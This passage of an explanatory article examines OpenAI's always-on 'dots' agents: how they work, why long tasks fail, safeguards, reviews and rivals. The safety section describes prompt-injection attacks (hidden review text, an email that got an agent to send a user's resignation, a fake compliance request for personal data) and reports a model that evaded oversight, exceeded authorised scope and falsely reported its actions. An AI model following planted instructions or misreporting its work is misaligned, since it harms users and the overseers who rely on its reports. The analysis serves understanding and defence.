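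The dot also draws on what it remembers. Riley reported that dots learn their owners' preferences from feedback, so the tester might have to explain only once that an editor wants invoices as PDFs. ChatGPT already had a similar memory. OpenAI introduced it in April 2024 as a set of facts that users asked ChatGPT to keep, and has since described it as a way to bring preferences, projects and constraints into new conversations. It is unclear how much of that system dots share. Memories can also go out of date, and if the dot used last year's rate, the invoice would be for the wrong amount. Hoeijmakers worries that people may find it hard to leave a product that has built up so much knowledge of their work.

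The dot does much of its work on its own cloud computer, which has a browser. Astra sends instructions to click, type or open a page, and the computer sends back the result. The output may be a finished file or a change on a website. For the invoice, a dot could fill in a template and save it without changing anything in the tester's accounts. The user can open the cloud computer at any time to watch. With permission, a dot can also work directly on the user's laptop, though presumably only while the laptop is on.

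Dots often fail on websites because the sites were designed for people. A page may change its layout, or ask the dot to log in again halfway through a job. oaoage reported that by December, dots could sign in with details saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager if the user approved. Working through a browser can also be slow. When a dot edited a Google document through its browser, Shipper watched the changes "crawl in", a delay he didn't see in ChatGPT's own documents.

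Plugins avoid some of this by connecting the dot directly to an app. The dot can ask an email service for every message from one editor since August and get them back as text, without having to find the search box. But a dot can't do everything in all of the 4,000 or more apps it can reach this way. OpenAI says in its general guide to connected apps that ChatGPT can take actions in only some apps, and that access also depends on the user's plan, region and workspace.

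Connections can fail too. To connect Google apps, users must approve every permission requested for the apps they choose, according to another OpenAI help page. If ChatGPT appears connected to Todoist, a to-do list app, but can't see or change any tasks, the user has to remove the connection on both sides and start again, according to Todoist. These pages cover ChatGPT in general, but a dot that uses the same plugins could have the same problems, and on a long task nobody may notice for days. A dot that had lost access to the tester's accounts could find no invoices and wrongly conclude that he had never sent any.

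For bigger jobs, a dot can start separate ChatGPT threads and supervise them. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes a dot as a never-ending chat with Astra that opens other chats in Codex or ChatGPT Work and reports on their progress. This summary is weak evidence by itself, but Shipper's dot also ran ChatGPT threads for him. Each thread gets instructions from the dot, does its part of the work and returns the result. This helps with long tasks because it keeps the dot's main conversation uncluttered. For example, a thread could read 300 emails and return three lines.

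*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Casey Newton's dot helped him complete a form for an insurance broker by tracking down the lease, looking things up on city websites and going through budget files. This work would divide well among separate threads, though the article doesn't say whether the dot used them. If it did, it would have had to tell each thread exactly what the broker was asking, and leaving something out could have produced a confident answer to the wrong question. The user can also lose track of where work is happening, as Shipper did in testing.

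The dot sends results and questions to its user through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The conversation carries over, so somebody who starts a project in ChatGPT doesn't have to explain it again in Slack. OpenAI began adding text messages for Pro users in the US on 28 October, and says in its release notes that these share the app's memory and plugins. In December it added a screen that lists what a dot is watching and working on, where users can check results and delete tasks. *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) also mentions a daily overview called a "Brief".

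*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration that follows the same pattern as the invoice. A dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. Waiting is sensible here, but a job can stall if the user misses the message. The tester would have earned nothing from his invoice if he had never opened the chat to approve it.

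### How a dot finds work on its own

The tester had forgotten the invoice, so he can't have asked for it. The more likely explanation is what OpenAI calls proactive research, though he may have given his dot a standing instruction to watch his billing. When a dot has no assigned task, it reads the user's connected apps and looks for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. The result may be a suggestion or finished work.

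During proactive research, a dot's connections to those apps are read-only, so it can't send a message or change a record. It could still prepare an invoice on its own computer, since that wouldn't alter anything of the tester's, but sending the invoice would require more than read-only access.

Noticing a missing invoice is difficult because the dot has to find evidence that the tester did the work and then establish that no invoice exists. A search that finds nothing is good evidence that there is no invoice only if the dot looked everywhere one might be. If the tester had billed the publication through an app he never connected, the dot would have prepared a duplicate.

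In any search for rare mistakes, false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. Suppose a freelancer finishes 200 jobs a year and forgets to bill four. If a dot caught 90% of the forgotten ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 196, it would raise about 3.6 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones, so only 27% of its alerts would be right. Too many false alerts could make a dot as tiresome as Pulse, OpenAI's retired morning briefing.

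A dot helps by comparing information that people rarely look at together. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, his dot warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request in Slack that he hadn't read.

Proactive research is also personal, because each dot works from the apps that its own user has connected. Reynar imagines a supplier emailing an office manager to say that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may well flag the email, but the colleagues who planned the budget and meant to cancel some licences will hear about it only if the manager tells them. Reynar's company sells a tool for sharing this sort of information, but the criticism is fair. Hoeijmakers also found that dots can't yet coordinate a handover between two people.

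### Why long tasks are hard

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail at most long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and success or failure at one step doesn't affect the others, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
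| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Small improvements in a model can therefore let it finish much longer jobs.

Real steps aren't independent, though, and the formula can be too pessimistic. If half of all jobs are easy, with 100% success at every step, and half are hard, with 98%, the average is still 99% per step. But over 100 steps, all the easy jobs succeed and so do about 13% of the hard ones, so the overall success rate is 57% rather than the 37% the formula gives.

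The formula also assumes that an agent never notices a mistake. If the agent checks every step, catches a share *c* of its errors and retries each failed step once, the chance of getting a step right rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. With *p* at 99% and *c* at 90%, that chance is about 99.89%, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, up from 37% without checks. Catching only half the errors still raises the job's success rate to 60%.

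This works only if the check can find errors that the model missed the first time. A model that is simply asked whether it is sure may repeat its original misunderstanding. A much better test for the invoice would be to compare the amount with the email in which the editor agreed the fee. Software is easier to check because programmers can run automatic tests after every change, which helps explain how Codex could spend more than 1,000 hours on builds and tests. It also matters that the check happens while the invoice is still a draft, because once it has gone out, the best a dot can do is apologise and send another. Approving the invoice gave the tester a last chance to spot a mistake, if he read it properly.

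The context window is another limit. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Astra with a window of 1 million tokens. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step, from web pages, emails and its own reasoning, would fill that window in 200 steps. Steps also get more expensive as the window fills. OpenAI launched Astra at $10 per million input tokens for developers, so a step with a nearly full window would cost almost $10, before any savings from reusing text that the system has already processed.

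Many long tasks also consist mostly of waiting. A publication may take 30 days to pay, and the model has nothing useful to do in the meantime. The simplest solution is to check at intervals, but checking every three minutes takes 14,400 checks over that period, compared with 30 for checking once a day. Having the payment itself wake the agent takes far less computation. On the day it launched dots, OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT automations that start when something changes in a connected app, but the release notes don't mention dots in connection with them.

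### Notes, compaction and background work

OpenAI has documented several remedies for these problems, but mostly for Astra and for its API (the service developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software). An experimental feature lets Astra keep notes during a long task and search its earlier context windows. Compaction replaces older context with a summary and keeps the full text of the latest steps, so that the model can continue the task.

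Each of these methods can lose different information. Suppose the tester's editor agreed a fee three weeks ago. Compaction might preserve the fact that the publication owes money but drop the amount. A note would include the amount if Astra had picked it out as important at the time. A search could recover the editor's exact words, but only if Astra had a reason to search for them. The three methods therefore work better together than alone.

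Losses also compound when compaction is repeated. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. An error in the summary may be worse than a gap, because the model no longer has the original text in its context to check it against. Rereading the original email or file is a good precaution before any irreversible action.

Some evidence suggests that preserving context makes a large difference. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in the standard test set-up, and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and used OpenAI's compaction. The two changes were tested together, so the gain can't be attributed to compaction alone. These games also differ greatly from office work, partly because a player can restart a level after a mistake.

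Asynchronous tool calls help with shorter waits. Ordinarily, a model calls a tool and waits for the result. With an asynchronous call, it continues with other work and picks up the result later. Three independent four-minute searches would take 12 minutes one after another but about four if they ran together. This helps less when each step depends on the one before, such as when a dot has to find a fee before it can put it on an invoice.

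For much longer jobs, OpenAI's *வெளியீட்டு குறிப்புகள்* (2026), a Tamil edition of the company's release notes, describes the Agents API, which entered public testing on 10 September. Developers can use it to run agents on OpenAI's computers in sessions that continue from one exchange to the next, while OpenAI handles compaction and recovery. Recovery means resuming an agent's work after an interruption. If a connection drops just after an agent sends an invoice, the software needs a record of that action, or the agent may send the invoice again.

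| Mechanism | OpenAI's release notes on dots | OpenAI's documents on Astra or its API |
|---|---|---|
| Work between conversations | Yes | Continuing sessions in the Agents API |
| Cloud computer | Yes, one for each dot | Hosted workspaces in the Agents API |
| Notes and search of earlier context | Not mentioned | Experimental feature for Astra |
| Compaction | Not mentioned | Available through the API |
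| Asynchronous tool calls | Not mentioned | Available through the API |
| Recovery after an interruption | Not mentioned | Part of the Agents API |

Dots probably use most of these, since OpenAI had built them for the same model only weeks earlier. They almost certainly use compaction or something very like it. If a dot is one never-ending chat, its conversation will eventually outgrow any context window, and the software must then shorten or drop old text. It is less certain that dots use the notes feature, because it was still experimental at Astra's launch and a dot's memory could serve some of the same purposes.

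## What keeps an always-on agent within its user's wishes?

OpenAI uses permissions, automatic checks and monitoring to keep a dot within its user's wishes. It says these make unwanted actions less likely but can't rule them out.

A chatbot that misunderstands its user gives a bad answer, which the user can ignore. A dot can do more damage because it has access to the user's accounts, acts while the user is away and reads text written by strangers. The main problem is the combination, which lets a stranger's words lead to an action in the user's name before anybody notices. An agent that never read outside text could go wrong only through its own mistakes, and one that read strangers' emails but couldn't act could at worst mislead its user.

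Small risks also add up when an agent runs continuously. Suppose a dot reads 200 emails and web pages a day, one in 10,000 of them contains an attack, and the dot's defences stop 99% of attacks. In a year it would read 73,000 items and meet about seven attacks, with a 7% chance that at least one succeeded. An agent that read 200 items once and was then closed would face a risk of about 0.02%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a dot may need stronger defences than an agent used occasionally.

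### How strangers can give an agent instructions

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that is meant to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI compares it to phishing and gives the example of an AI researching a holiday that finds instructions hidden in a review. A guesthouse owner might write, in white letters on a white background, that any AI assistant reading the page should call this the best place in town. An agent would read the sentence, which a person wouldn't see, and might put the guesthouse at the top of its list.

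This can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the guesthouse's web page as text, and it has to work out whose words count as instructions. Developers can train a model to ignore commands from web pages, but training only makes the model less likely to follow them, and a clever enough attack may still succeed.

The consequences can be much worse than a biased list of guesthouses. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an article about OpenAI's web browser, describes an attack in which an agent asked to draft an out-of-office reply instead followed instructions hidden in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI said it had since trained the browser's agent against such attacks.

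Some attacks look like ordinary office emails. In 2025, outside researchers reported one to OpenAI that was written like a routine procedure. The email said the assistant had full authorisation to collect an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. A filter that searches for suspicious commands could easily miss it, because real companies send emails like this.

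The 50% figure comes from one attack on an older version of ChatGPT, so it is not an estimate of the risk with dots. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI now trains its agents continuously against an automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed. But OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security guide, quotes OpenAI as saying that the defences for dots reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

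### One email, from draft to delivery

The early tester's forgotten invoice illustrates how the safeguards work together. Suppose his dot has prepared the invoice and now needs to email it to the publication. The checks probably apply in roughly the order below, though the exact order is a guess.

The dot first needs permission to use the email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected app or act in it. They don't change the access that the email provider has granted. If the tester allowed the connection to send email and later told ChatGPT not to, only OpenAI's software would stop the dot from sending it. To remove the dot's ability to send email, he would have to disconnect the account or change the access on the provider's side.

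The dot couldn't send the invoice during proactive research, when its access to apps is read-only. But it would still read text written by strangers, and an instruction planted there could influence what it suggests afterwards. Information can also leak despite read-only access to apps. A web address can contain text copied from an email, so opening a page can pass that text to the site's owner. The dot's browser has an "Always ask" setting, which makes the dot check with its user before opening each new site. OpenAI also offers "Always allow" but doesn't recommend it.

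Custom Rules let users set their own limits. The tester could tell his dot never to email a client without asking. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is happy for an AI to find a better deal on her internet bill but doesn't want it to sign her up with a new provider. Her limit makes a good rule because it names a specific action, whereas "Be careful with money" would leave the dot to decide what counts as careful. With any rule, though, the user has to think of the problem in advance.

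The email then has to pass auto-review, OpenAI's separate check of an action before the dot carries it out. Riley reported that auto-review applies to actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information, and sending an invoice shares information. A second check is useful because the model that wrote the email has already acted on whatever reasoning led to it. The check helps less if auto-review makes the same mistakes as the dot. If an attack gets past the dot one time in 20 and past auto-review one time in 20, and the two fail independently, it gets past both one time in 400. If every attack that gets past the dot also gets past auto-review, it still gets past both one time in 20.

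The tester's dot also waited for his approval. Once he gave it, the dot could send the email while a monitoring system checked for safety concerns. Monitoring can pause or stop a dot, which might prevent another bad email but can't unsend one. The user can also pause the dot or open its activity list to see each step of a task.

Suppose a stranger, posing as the publication, had written to say that invoices should go to a new address. The message would contain no strange commands, and the tester does want his dot to send invoices. Auto-review might detect that the address doesn't match earlier emails, and the tester might notice too if he checked the address as well as the amount. A Custom Rule requiring approval for every new recipient would be a better safeguard because it would stop the email even if the dot treated the message as genuine, though the tester would still have to check the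 address before approving it.

OpenAI treats other actions differently depending on how much harm they could do. Xcelcor's guide, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, describes these limits:

| Action | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Opening a new website | The dot asks first, if the user has chosen "Always ask" |
| Signing in with a saved login | The user approves the login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
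| Making a payment or a booking | OpenAI designed the dot to ask first |
| Transferring money or changing a password | The user has to take over |

The sign-in rule protects the password better than it protects the account. With 1Password, the user checks the web address and approves a saved login, and OpenAI says the model never sees the password. But one approval can cover many visits, including some the user didn't have in mind, unless the user clears the dot's cookies to sign it out. These safeguards also don't protect a password that someone pastes into the chat.

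Each dot also has a separate workspace, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists among the main protections. If the dot opens a harmful file on its cloud computer, the file isn't on the user's laptop. Letting the dot work directly on the laptop gives up much of this benefit.

Memory is harder for users to control. Dots and ChatGPT share memories, and users can't currently view or delete a dot's memories one at a time. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete what the dot already has. If a planted instruction got into a dot's memory, it could affect the dot's work for weeks, and the user would have no list of memories to check for it.

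OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, calls the use of several layers "defense in depth." The principle is sound, but its value depends on how often each layer fails and how often they fail together. Neither Riley nor Xcelcor gives these figures for dots. When OpenAI introduced texting in October, its release notes mentioned extensive penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but didn't give the results. Xcelcor's guide, from 3 December, warns of prompt injection but doesn't describe a case involving a dot. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake or go unnoticed.

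### What OpenAI found in its models

The model inside a dot matters as much as the checks around it, and Astra is unusually capable. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

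This rating measures ability, and a model can have an ability without misusing it. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so dots presumably can't use them fully. The rating still matters for dots because a model that can find flaws in well-protected systems might find one in its own workspace. After July's Hugging Face breach, that risk isn't purely theoretical.

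OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models. Companies can monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. If that reasoning leaves out what led to an action, a reader may miss the warning signs. When Astra was released, Axios reported that it did worse in evaluations of whether a model could evade oversight, a decline OpenAI called serious. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would need stronger methods, such as monitoring the activity inside the model or getting it to write down more of its reasoning.

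OpenAI said, as reassurance, that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. That helps with something like a long attempt to break out of a workspace, but much less with a single bad email, which takes hardly any reasoning to write. Checks on the action itself, such as comparing the recipient's address with earlier emails, should be less affected because they don't depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

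On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported the decision that evening in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which an always-on agent needs to do.

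Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions. Casey Newton was blunter about the second problem, saying the model "regularly deceived users" about what it had and hadn't done (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*).

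False reports are especially harmful from an agent that works while its user is away, because the user learns about most of the work from the agent. If the tester's dot told him it had sent the invoice when it hadn't, he might wait a month for payment on an invoice the publication never received. The activity list would be a useful check if ordinary software, rather than the model, records the steps.

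OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model in dots, is much better aligned than the one it cancelled, meaning that it behaves more as users and OpenAI intend. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president, said at Astra's release that OpenAI took particular care to teach it "to stay in bounds of what the user intended". But being better aligned than a model that OpenAI judged unfit to release is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show how often Astra oversteps or misreports its work.

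The cancellation is also evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company tested for the two failures that matter most in an agent, found them and cancelled a release just before its biggest event of the year. It had obvious reasons to hide such a result, which makes its account more believable. The episode suggests that a newer and more capable model can be less trustworthy, so OpenAI needs to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model that runs dots.

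Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the findings. For dots, the most useful finding would be how often an unwanted action gets past all the checks.

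### Who is responsible for a dot's mistakes?

OpenAI holds that users should make the important decisions. Its launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes permissions, reviews and approvals under the heading "You're always in control". The company also tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

One objection is that this makes users responsible for problems they often can't see. OpenAI designs the dot, chooses the model and decides when both are ready to sell, but the user has to catch the errors. A warning also protects OpenAI, which can point out after a bad email that the user approved it. People are also likely to read approval requests less carefully as a dot sends more of them.

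OpenAI's earlier safety advice strengthens the objection. The Decoder reported that the company told users of its agents to give explicit instructions and avoid broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The advice predates dots, but a user who followed it strictly would lose much of a dot's main attraction, which is that it can take over an ongoing responsibility and find work for itself.

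Even so, it makes sense to leave some decisions to the user. The tester knows what fee he agreed to and whether he'd rather wait a week before sending a bill, and OpenAI doesn't. But he is much less able to spot a hidden instruction on a web page or tell that a model has left something out of its report, while OpenAI can test for both across a very large number of tasks. It would therefore be reasonable to hold users responsible for their choices and OpenAI for attacks and deception that a careful user couldn't detect. An approval prompt doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the user clicks the same button in both.

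OpenAI also has its own checks, auto-review and monitoring, and it makes users carry out the most sensitive actions themselves. These measures have a downside for the company, since every interruption makes a dot less convenient.

Other people have much less protection, because they never agreed to deal with a dot. Newton's dot answered a bookkeeper's questions and, with Newton's permission, emailed his speaking agent. If an answer had been wrong, the bookkeeper might have had to redo the accounts, but only Newton could change the dot's settings. On personal plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI can use a dot's work, including data from connected apps, for training. Somebody who sends a private email to a dot's user has no say in that setting.

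Some of OpenAI's limits do protect outsiders. A dot can text only its own user, not the user's contacts, and auto-review can stop an email that would share somebody else's information. Newton thought that both the risks and the benefits were real, and that the company that managed the risks best would have a big business. That gives OpenAI a good reason to protect its subscribers, who can cancel if a dot lets them down. OpenAI has less commercial reason to prevent harm to the bookkeeper, who has no subscription to cancel.

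## How well do dots work, and how do they compare with their rivals?

Reviewers have found dots useful for email, scheduling and office paperwork, and reviews from November and December had fewer complaints than those from launch. How reliably dots finish long jobs is much less certain, because no reviewer counted failed jobs and the closest test of long work doesn't measure dots.

### The first week

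At DevDay, before most people could try a dot, the audience saw one respond slowly. Holly Li, who works on OpenAI's products, asked a dot nicknamed Dottie for an update on user testing from the night before. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that the dot acknowledged the request and then went silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked again, it replied that it was still checking, and she joked that Dottie was having a "slow morning".

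A ten-second delay is trivial in a job that takes hours, and one stumble on stage is almost no evidence of how often dots fail. But this stumble was more awkward because Li was asking for a report on the previous night's testing, and having that ready by morning is much of the reason to own an agent that works overnight.

Shipper's review is better evidence, because he used a dot for real work for several days. It sorted his Slack requests and emails so that he could deal with them without opening his inbox. He began using it when he would once have started a new Codex thread, and it became the main way he used ChatGPT. But he called it "too buggy for me to recommend now". Messages went missing, he had frequent trouble with permissions, and the dot often couldn't connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. He advised most people to wait a week or two.

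A dropped message does more harm with a dot than with a chatbot, whose users notice at once when they get no answer and ask again. If someone tells a dot to watch for a contract and the message never arrives, they may find out only after the deadline. Shipper also reviews AI products for a living, so he may tolerate more faults than most subscribers would.

Casey Newton of Platformer had a better experience. After limited testing, he found his dot highly capable, intuitive and focused on real work, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. The dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and turned the transcript of a team meeting into an agenda. Newton estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his own effort.

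At $60 an hour, the hour and three-quarters Newton saved would be worth $105, slightly more than a month of the cheapest plan that then included a dot. But his figure depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken him, and any error found later would reduce the saving.

The two men also used their dots differently. Most of Newton's tasks ended in a short piece of text that he could check in a minute. Shipper's dot worked through a browser and supervised other threads, which gave it more ways to fail. Without a count of failed tasks, it's hard to tell whose experience was more typical.

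Three days after DevDay, Voorhees (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Dots* that he was using his dot more and more. He particularly liked that it started with very little access and requested more only when a task required it, so he could get used to each step. Shipper had almost the opposite experience with permissions, but was testing the product before its release.

Voorhees's complaints were mostly about the design. A dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and he had to authorise each Mac on the machine itself. He works at one desktop Mac and keeps two smaller ones running scripts. To update a script from his laptop in a coffee shop, he first had to reach the other machine remotely, authorise the dot there and switch back, which wasn't always possible on bad Wi-Fi.

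Voorhees also found it a nuisance to have only one dot, because every subject ended up in the same conversation and he couldn't search it. When an idea grew into a real project, he moved it to a Codex thread and let the dot manage it, which worked reliably. Waiting two weeks for bug fixes, as Shipper suggested, would not have eased these limits.

### Later reviews and the early faults

The most useful later review is *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026), from mid-November. Radochia gave the same tasks to a dot and to Muse, Meta's rival agent. Each searched eBay several times a day for old computer equipment and looked through his email for anything important he had missed. He found the dot did these jobs just as well as Muse. Both also planned sensible routes and hotels for a drive to Florida, though he thought Muse did an excellent job and the dot a decent one.

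Radochia judged the dot more versatile than Muse, mainly because it had access to his other work in ChatGPT. He uses Codex to get modern computers to communicate with much older ones, and the dot could manage those projects without him explaining them again. He still chose to stay with Muse for now. Muse was free, while a dot then required a $100 plan, and he admitted that price affected his view of both products. OpenAI added dots to the $20 plan 18 days later, so his verdict might now be different.

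The December reviews are more positive but less detailed. Ortiz, who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot on her phone and soon began receiving observations that "honestly amazed" her, though she didn't give examples. Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that his dot had already spotted something he had completely missed.

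Both reviewers were impressed by help they hadn't asked for, which is the hardest kind for a user to judge. If ten things go wrong in a user's week and a dot catches three, the user gets three pleasant surprises and may never learn about the other seven. A dot that catches 30% of problems and one that catches 90% could therefore both earn enthusiastic reviews, particularly in the first few days.

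Hoeijmakers was more measured. He read OpenAI's announcement several times without understanding what was new, because he could already give AI access to his documents and calendar and automate recurring tasks. After a few days he decided that the value probably lay more in persistence and initiative than in intelligence. He wants his dot to track what he calls open loops, such as an email that needs an answer or a proposal awaiting a decision, and otherwise to leave him alone. That is a sensible test for a dot, but a few days isn't long enough to run it, because many open loops take weeks to close.

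OpenAI has dealt with some of the early complaints, but there is no firm evidence that it fixed the bugs that worried Shipper most.

| Early problem | Reported by | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped messages and trouble with permissions | Shipper | Possibly fixed. Ortiz and Hoeijmakers don't mention either problem |
| Failed connections to the in-app browser | Shipper | Unclear. Dots can now use saved logins, but that solves a different problem |
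| Confusion about where work is happening | Shipper | Improved. A new screen lists tasks, and users can stop or redirect them |
| Only one dot per person | Voorhees | OpenAI has said it plans to offer more |
| One Mac at a time, and no search in the dot's conversation | Voorhees | Unclear |
| A $100 monthly price | Radochia | Fixed. The $20 plan includes a dot |

The lack of complaints in December is weak evidence of a fix. Ortiz and Hoeijmakers described what they liked about dots and didn't set out to test them for faults, and they may have used the browser much less than Shipper did. Radochia's test is slightly stronger evidence, because searches that run several times a day give a dot many chances to fail.

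### Tests of long work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is probably the closest available test of how well agents handle long jobs. It uses projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good, with no partial credit for work that falls slightly short.

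When the index came out, the best agent produced acceptable results on only 2.5% of the projects. That was more than ten months before OpenAI released Astra, so the figure doesn't indicate how dots' model would score.

Even a current score for Astra wouldn't translate directly into a success rate for dots. Few people would ask a dot to produce an architectural drawing, and many of the jobs they give it, such as finding a lease for an insurance form, are much shorter. The index also leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client, whereas a dot can stop and ask its user a question. In other ways the index is easier than a dot's work, because an agent doesn't have to remember what happened last week or notice a job that nobody assigned.

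An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person has to do the whole job themselves after every failure, the average time spent is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*. For a three-hour job with a half-hour check, the average would be 2 hours at a success rate of 50% and 1 hour and 6 minutes at 80%. At 25% it would be 2 hours and 45 minutes, a saving of only 15 minutes.

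Delegating saves time on average whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*, which is about 17% in this example. But the formula holds only if the check catches every failure. If a dot sends a client the wrong figures and nobody notices, the mistake could do far more harm than the loss of three hours.

A newer model could also improve how dots handle large jobs. Theo Browne, a developer who tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, told OpenAI in a letter that Willison quotes that on long tasks the model could bring in many subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job) and manage them pretty well. A dot needs the same skill to supervise its threads. Willison had also seen complaints that the model could communicate confusingly, which would be a nuisance for a user who depends on a dot's reports.

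Neither the index nor Browne's letter measures a dot as people use it. A direct test would have to follow dots in ordinary people's accounts for weeks and count the jobs they finished, the problems they missed, the false alarms they raised and the unwanted actions they took.

### Dots and their rivals

Leo named Grok Bot and Hermes Agent as competitors, while the launch coverage focused more on Muse. OpenClaw also belongs in the comparison, because people were using it as a personal agent long before OpenAI or Meta offered one.

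| Agent | Maker | First release | Where it runs | Model | Price | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Its own cloud computer | GPT-6 Astra | Included in plans from $20 a month | Office work and household tasks |
| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026, in the US | Its own cloud computer | Presumably Meta's own | Mostly free, with subscriptions for heavy users | Errands, shopping and email |
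| Grok Bot | SpaceXAI | By September 2026 | Unclear | Presumably Grok | Unclear | Several agents working side by side |
| Hermes Agent | Nous Research | February 2026 | The user's computer or a rented server | The user's choice | Free software, plus the cost of the model | Automation that users set up themselves |
| OpenClaw | Peter Steinberger and volunteers | November 2025 | The user's computer or a rented server | The user's choice | Free software, plus the cost of the model | A personal agent reached through messaging apps |

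The biggest difference is who sets up the agent. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and change. A user has to install the software, connect it to a model and keep a computer running for it. With Muse or a dot, the company does all this. Radochia needed only his Meta account to start using Muse, and it looked to him like an ordinary conversation in Facebook Messenger.

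In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, the product designer Polat (2026) argues that this convenience explains most of Muse's success. He sees nothing fundamentally new in Muse. He says all its main parts had existed for over a year in products such as Codex, Claude Code, Hermes and OpenClaw, and anybody willing to tinker could have done the same things six months earlier. OpenClaw had actually been out for only about 11 months when he wrote. Hoeijmakers independently reached much the same view of dots, and he attributes their value partly to OpenAI having assembled the pieces for him.

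Hermes Agent is therefore a rival to dots mainly for people with some technical skill. Those who already run it may see little reason to pay OpenAI, but it is unlikely to attract someone who wants help with an internet bill. Grok Bot is closer to what Leo described, and Shipper thought that Grok Bot, Muse and dots even looked alike.

Free software isn't necessarily cheaper to run. If a self-hosted agent wakes every half hour and sends 20,000 tokens to the model each time, it sends 960,000 tokens a day. At Astra's launch price for developers, $10 per million input tokens, that would cost about $9.60 a day, or $288 a month, before any discount for repeated text and without counting the model's replies. A less expensive model or less frequent checks would reduce the bill considerably, but the example helps explain why a $20 plan with a dot may be a bargain and why OpenAI was cautious about offering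 one.

Running the agent yourself eases Hoeijmakers's worry about being unable to leave. OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the user's machine, so the user can read them, copy them or switch to another company's model without starting again. But an agent installed on someone's main computer can damage files there, which a dot's separate cloud computer helps prevent.

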